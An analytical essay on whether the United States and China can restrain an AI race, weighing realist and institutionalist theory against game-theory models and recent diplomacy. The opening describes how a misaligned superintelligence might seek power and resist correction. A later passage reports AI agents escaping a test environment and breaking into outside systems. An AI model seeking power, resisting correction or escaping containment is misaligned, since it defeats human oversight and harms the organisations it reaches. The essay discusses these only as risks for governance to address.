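The third risk comes from how developers train AI. They reward a system for behaving as they want, but they can't tell from this why it behaves that way, and it may act differently once deployed. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues point out that this closely resembles realist reasoning about states. Humans and an AI could even end up in a security dilemma, each tempted to strike first.

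Nobody knows how likely this is. Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which isn't the same as expecting a catastrophe. A race would probably raise the danger by leaving less time for safety research and rewarding whoever skipped it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

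Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a lead large enough that it could slow down and make its AI safe when the time came. Rendall and colleagues respond that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

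The risk of losing control of AI also weakens the usual worry about relative gains. A catastrophe that ruined both countries would leave neither ahead, so both have an interest in preventing it, however much they distrust each other. They could still disagree over how to share the burden of prevention.

### When does restraint pay?

An invented example shows how the size of the risk changes what a self-interested state should do. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a state, and a rival's win is worth −100. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A catastrophe costs each state 1,000, and its probability is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do.

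A state that races alone can expect 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, and the state that holds back can expect −100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each can expect −1,000*p*. The table gives the results for one state.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 5%, *p* = 10% | 0 | 45 | −145 | −100 |
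| *q* = 15%, *p* = 20% | 0 | −65 | −235 | −200 |
| *q* = 15%, *p* = 30% | 0 | −65 | −235 | −300 |

With risks of 5% and 10%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 45 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −100 rather than −145 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −100, though both would have preferred the 0 from both holding back.

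At 15% and 20%, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. This is Jervis's stag hunt, which Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think describes the AI competition better than a race does. Trust now matters, but perhaps less than expected, because a state should hold back if it sees more than a 35% chance that its rival will too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests building that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill.

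At 15% and 30%, a government is better off holding back even if its rival races, because joining in would raise the risk of catastrophe too much. If both governments believe these numbers, they don't need a treaty to hold back.

The choice also depends on how bad it is to come second. Suppose a government considers a rival's win as bad as the catastrophe and scores both at −1,000. This attitude was once summed up as "better dead than Red". Even with risks of 15% and 30%, the government would race if it expected its rival to race, because racing would score −615 and holding back −1,000. It would hold back only if it were at least about 86% sure that its rival would too. A realist who fears Chinese dominance that much can therefore accept the warnings about loss of control and still want to race.

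### What the published models find

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built a fuller version of this game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two states decide once whether to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers, and a state that pauses has none. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

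In their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, both pause regardless. More uncertainty about the technology, or a smaller prize for winning, makes pausing easier.

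The results change if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader is then willing to pause, but the state behind will join it only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, because the lead that lets Washington slow down also gives Beijing more reason to race. The result fits an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the balance between them. But Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the two sides are level, so near-equality makes a race harder to leave even though it helps an existing agreement hold.

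Their proposed moratorium is milder than the name suggests. In the model, states that pause can still reach superintelligence, and one of them still wins, but with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to a careful race than to a ban, and it assumes a level of safety that few safety researchers would promise. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

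*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND's 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also includes what a state earns from AI along the way and what it believes about costs and timing. Roussel and colleagues say this lets the model cover both the prisoner's dilemma and the problem of trust. The earnings matter because a state that holds back gives up economic growth now to avoid a catastrophe that may never happen. The invented example and the moratorium model both leave out these earnings, so they probably understate what a state loses by holding back.

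Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach the most confident conclusion, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That can be true if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, but a government that put that risk at 5% would have no reason to agree. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to end up worse off, and predicts that voluntary pauses will fail there because they leave each side's incentives unchanged. The two works disagree more about which numerical assumptions are realistic than about logic.

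Fudenberg and Koh more realistically let the players adjust their speed continuously instead of making a single decision. In their model, a disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They too find that players race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. When the two players are equally advanced, both do better by holding back if the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit growth from racing.

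### Cooperation that needs no inspectors

No state gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control, even if it gets nothing in return. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing largely avoids Dodge and Hochberg's objection because it doesn't depend on China keeping an agreement.

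Sharing AI safety techniques with China could still strengthen it as a rival, because some of them also make AI more capable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Washington should probably want even its adversaries to have it.

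Safer AI might also encourage racing. In the invented example, cutting the risks from 15% and 20% to 5% and 10% turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that faster progress on safety favours restraint, because developers in their model can keep advancing without risk as long as they stay behind the safety research. Sharing safety research may therefore help if it speeds up careful development, but it could backfire if it only makes reckless development slightly less deadly.

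Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his broader approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange warnings and methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He considers trust unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials can usually tell from a detailed technical discussion whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, without having to believe a Chinese promise. Without such contact, each government will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety.

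Even a fairly suspicious realist could accept this kind of cooperation, but it would not slow AI development, and Sheehan admits that it may not be enough. Salib wants an agreement on the pace of development and would have Washington threaten to throttle China's progress to get one. Sheehan would keep chip controls out of the safety talks because he doubts that a government will do safety work well if it does it only as a concession. He is probably right about research, which is hard to do well under duress. But a limit on pace would require both countries to give something up, and states have often needed pressure to do that.

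Pressure would also confirm the suspicion of some in Beijing that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has given this warning. Dodge and Hochberg have much the same suspicion about China's proposals.

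## What do liberal institutionalists say realists get wrong?

Liberal institutionalists think realists underrate how much self-interested states can agree on. They accept that states live under anarchy, and they don't expect Washington and Beijing to stop suspecting each other. The theory's main source is *After Hegemony* (1984), by the American political scientist Robert Keohane. Many scholars then believed that international economic rules needed a dominant state to uphold them. Keohane wanted to explain why the rules the United States had set up after 1945 survived as American dominance faded.

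### How rules could help rivals

Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Two states are in harmony when each one's preferred policies already suit the other, so they have nothing to negotiate. They cooperate when they change their policies to suit each other, which they need to do only if their interests partly conflict. Rivalry over AI therefore doesn't prove that the United States and China can't cooperate on it.

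Keohane's explanation borrows from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome without a government directing them if the law makes clear who is liable for what, bargaining costs nothing and everyone is fully informed. None of these conditions holds between states. Keohane argues that institutions, which for him include informal rules as well as organisations, bring states closer to all three.

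He emphasizes information most. A used-car buyer who worries that the seller knows about a hidden fault may turn down a good car. A government may turn down a good treaty out of the same worry, which inspections and regular reports reduce. Institutions also make bargaining easier. Once governments have a forum with staff and procedures, later agreements take less effort than the first, and governments can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. Clear rules also make reputation matter, because other governments can see when a state has broken its word and may offer it worse terms next time.

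In a single prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating. But if the two sides expect to meet again, each can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane developed this point in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985).

Suppose that in each round mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing is worth 1, and cheating on a restrained rival is worth 5. Once the victim discovers the cheating, it races in every later round. If *w* is the probability of another round, restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so restraint is at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least 50%. If the victim needs two rounds to notice, the cheater gets 5 twice, and *w* has to be at least 71%. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain.

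Axelrod and Keohane list reliable information, quick feedback, long time horizons and fairly regular stakes among the conditions that help cooperation. Advanced AI could make the stakes much less regular. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that a single breach might be powerful enough to make later retaliation impossible. If so, repeated dealings might support agreements about today's AI but stop working as superintelligence gets close.

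### Mearsheimer's attack and the reply

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95), Mearsheimer argued that institutions have almost no independent effect and that powerful states create them to suit themselves. He thought the Soviet threat, much more than NATO's rules, had held the Western alliance together. He also thought Keohane had dealt with only half the problem, because better information may deter cheating but doesn't remove the worry about relative gains. And he argued that cheating is more dangerous in military matters than in trade, because the victim of a broken arms treaty could lose a war before it could retaliate.

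Keohane and Lisa Martin replied to Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that powerful states shape institutions, but asked why governments put so much effort into bodies that supposedly make no difference. They argued that relative gains matter more in some situations than in others, and that even where they matter, institutions can help by showing how much each state is gaining, so that the partners can even out the gains. Mearsheimer wanted cases in which states had cooperated because of an institution and would not have done so without it. This standard is demanding but reasonable for a theory about what institutions cause.

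The small number of leading AI powers supports institutionalists on policing agreements but realists on relative gains. Axelrod and Keohane thought cooperation was easier among few players because each can tell who cheated. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, applies similar reasoning to AI. It puts the frontier at perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade restrictions had to reach in 2019. But Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. With many states, losing ground to one partner matters less if a state gains on the others, but the United States and China cannot offset their losses to each other this way in AI.

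### Promises that cost little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a different objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may comply with their treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had found that states nearly always comply and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

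George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating while others comply, and the heavier the punishment has to be to deter it. They still thought deep agreements were possible. Governments cut tariffs in successive rounds of talks from 1947, and in 1995 they gave the new World Trade Organization a stronger procedure for settling disputes, which can end in authorised retaliation. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, only the other would be strong enough to punish it.

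### Which agreement suits which risk?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager combine realist and institutionalist reasoning. Where states merely need to coordinate, as over technical standards, shared norms can do most of the work. Where each gains by cutting corners, someone has to enforce the rules. Their main options are these:

| Arrangement | Risk it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National standards, harmonised between countries | Unsafe civilian products and conflicting rules | Governments can exempt their own military work |
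| A non-proliferation club, whose few members keep the technology and agree on how to use it | Terrorists or small states obtaining dangerous AI | Members can go on racing one another |
| Verifiable limits on development | Accidents and racing among the leaders | Great powers may refuse the inspections |
| An international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI | Racing and accidents, with less intrusive monitoring | A state that captured the body would gain enormous power |

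Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the club the most feasible because it lets the great powers keep their advantages. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But a club is enough only if the risks level off. Once Washington and Moscow could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads added little, so they could agree to cut them. If each advance in AI keeps bringing a real advantage, club members will keep taking risks to get it.

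They find no clear case of great powers accepting verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons isn't a clear case because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, the treaty had no proper inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year limited missile defences that didn't yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

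Their related claim, that great powers have not submitted to monitoring as invasive as the nuclear inspections of smaller states, is too strong. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and the Soviet Union and then Russia stationed inspectors outside a plant in Utah. But both countries kept comparable missiles on ships and aircraft, so the point about substitutes still holds.

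Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the leaders are level, so limits could make a race worse by keeping them level. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also think limits are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will win, since a state that expects to win has less reason to accept them.

A realist can accept most of this and say the club is just an institution that reflects power, as Mearsheimer would predict. The harder problem for institutionalists is that the club needs China as a member, while American chip controls treat China as a country to keep out.

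### Small steps without trust

Scott Singer, who works on China at the Carnegie Endowment, looks for an option between comprehensive treaties and no talks at all in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026). He wants a series of narrow agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing ways to verify later promises. As an example of a shared danger, he cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into the internal systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. If a Chinese company were the next accidental victim, Beijing would want to know quickly that the breach wasn't an attack.

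Neither country can yet evaluate with confidence whether a model is safe, and officials fear that technical exchanges would help their rival. Singer wants specialists to compare general approaches but withhold tactical details. For instance, they could discuss how to test more models for more kinds of threat without revealing how they provoke unsafe behaviour. American experts might also explain the broad criteria they used to decide who could access Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

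Singer goes further than Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" by expecting each small agreement to build the understanding and trust needed for larger ones. Keohane's theory also gives reasons to expect this, since each round of talks produces information and makes the next round easier. A realist would answer, citing Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, that governments can take many shallow steps without ever taking a deep one, because the incentive to cheat grows with each step while the means of punishment may not. The investment in verification that Singer proposes would help detect cheating, but the two countries would still have to agree on what happens after cheating is detected.

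### Whose security?

Other critics target "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must therefore lead. Aschenbrenner holds this view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something similar in 2025, when he suggested that chip controls could give the United States and its allies at least a temporary monopoly on the most powerful models.

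Liberal institutionalists mainly object that a policy can make one country more secure without making the world more secure. A large American lead might reassure Americans while giving China and other states reason to band together against the United States. If China were only slightly behind, the United States might need threats or force to keep its monopoly. Liberal institutionalists also think governments choose what to treat as a security threat. They would restrict AI that helps make weapons, for example, without treating every useful model as a step towards war.

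Defensive realists already agree with much of this criticism, so "AGI realism" is a misleading name for a view whose logic is closest to offensive realism. An offensive realist would reply that no government is in charge of international security, so a state that puts international security ahead of its own is trusting others to do the same. This argument works against unilateral US restraint, but less well against mutual restraint. Offensive realists would also doubt that officials can remove a threat by talking when a rival's AI could really be used against them.

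Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo" gives the critics some historical support. She argues that moral and political revulsion helps explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains Soviet and American restraint towards each other fairly well. It explains less well why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991, though Washington also had little military need to.

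### What the governments have agreed so far

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus calls the statement non-binding, but says it went further than any step the two countries had taken together on other shared problems in a decade and a half. That is an exaggeration, since they made a joint announcement on climate change in 2014 and agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The Pentagon had adopted much the same rule on nuclear weapons in 2022, so the United States gave up almost nothing in Lima.

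The security firm FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions after the hacking agreement, but the decline had started about a year before it. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. This case shows how hard it is to meet Mearsheimer's demand for proof that an agreement caused the good behaviour that followed.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with a session due in November, and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government still calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the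 other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent's wording does not specify what counts as major, and neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military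 AI*, 2026).

Wider efforts to govern AI have divided the United States and China. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither country signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety.

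Both theories can explain most of these events.

| Event | Realist explanation | Institutionalist explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | It cost neither side anything | A shared interest became a public rule that later talks could extend |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Rivals talk while they compete, as in the Cold War | Regular contact supplies information and makes further deals cheaper |
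| Shenzhen talks, 2026 | Leaders kept the terms too vague to bind them | The subject widened from nuclear weapons to other military uses |
| China's proposed organisation | A rising power wants rules that suit it | Even a great power thinks institutions are worth having |
| Paris Call | The states with most to lose stayed out | Other states can set norms that the great powers may join later |

Realism explains this record as a whole more easily. The agreements between Washington and Beijing are shallow, and none of them covers the chips and computing power on which a lead in AI depends. But institutionalists would also expect cooperation to start with promises about shared dangers that require little of either side, and the dialogue is too new to have changed anyone's reputation.

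Institutionalists would have better evidence if a government kept an agreement after it became disadvantageous. For example, if Washington and Beijing spelled out the Shenzhen understanding, and one of them then shelved a useful autonomous weapon because of it, without any threat from the other, realists would find that hard to explain. Institutionalists would have the same difficulty if a government dropped the promise as soon as the weapon worked, as Washington dropped the limits on missile defence.

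The incident channel could provide a test sooner. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, so even an existing line may go unanswered. An offensive realist would expect each government to use the AI channel to complain about the other's accidents and to keep quiet about its own, especially those that revealed what its models could do. If either country disclosed an embarrassing failure before the other found out, and the other shared a comparable one in response, the channel would be working as Keohane thought institutions could.
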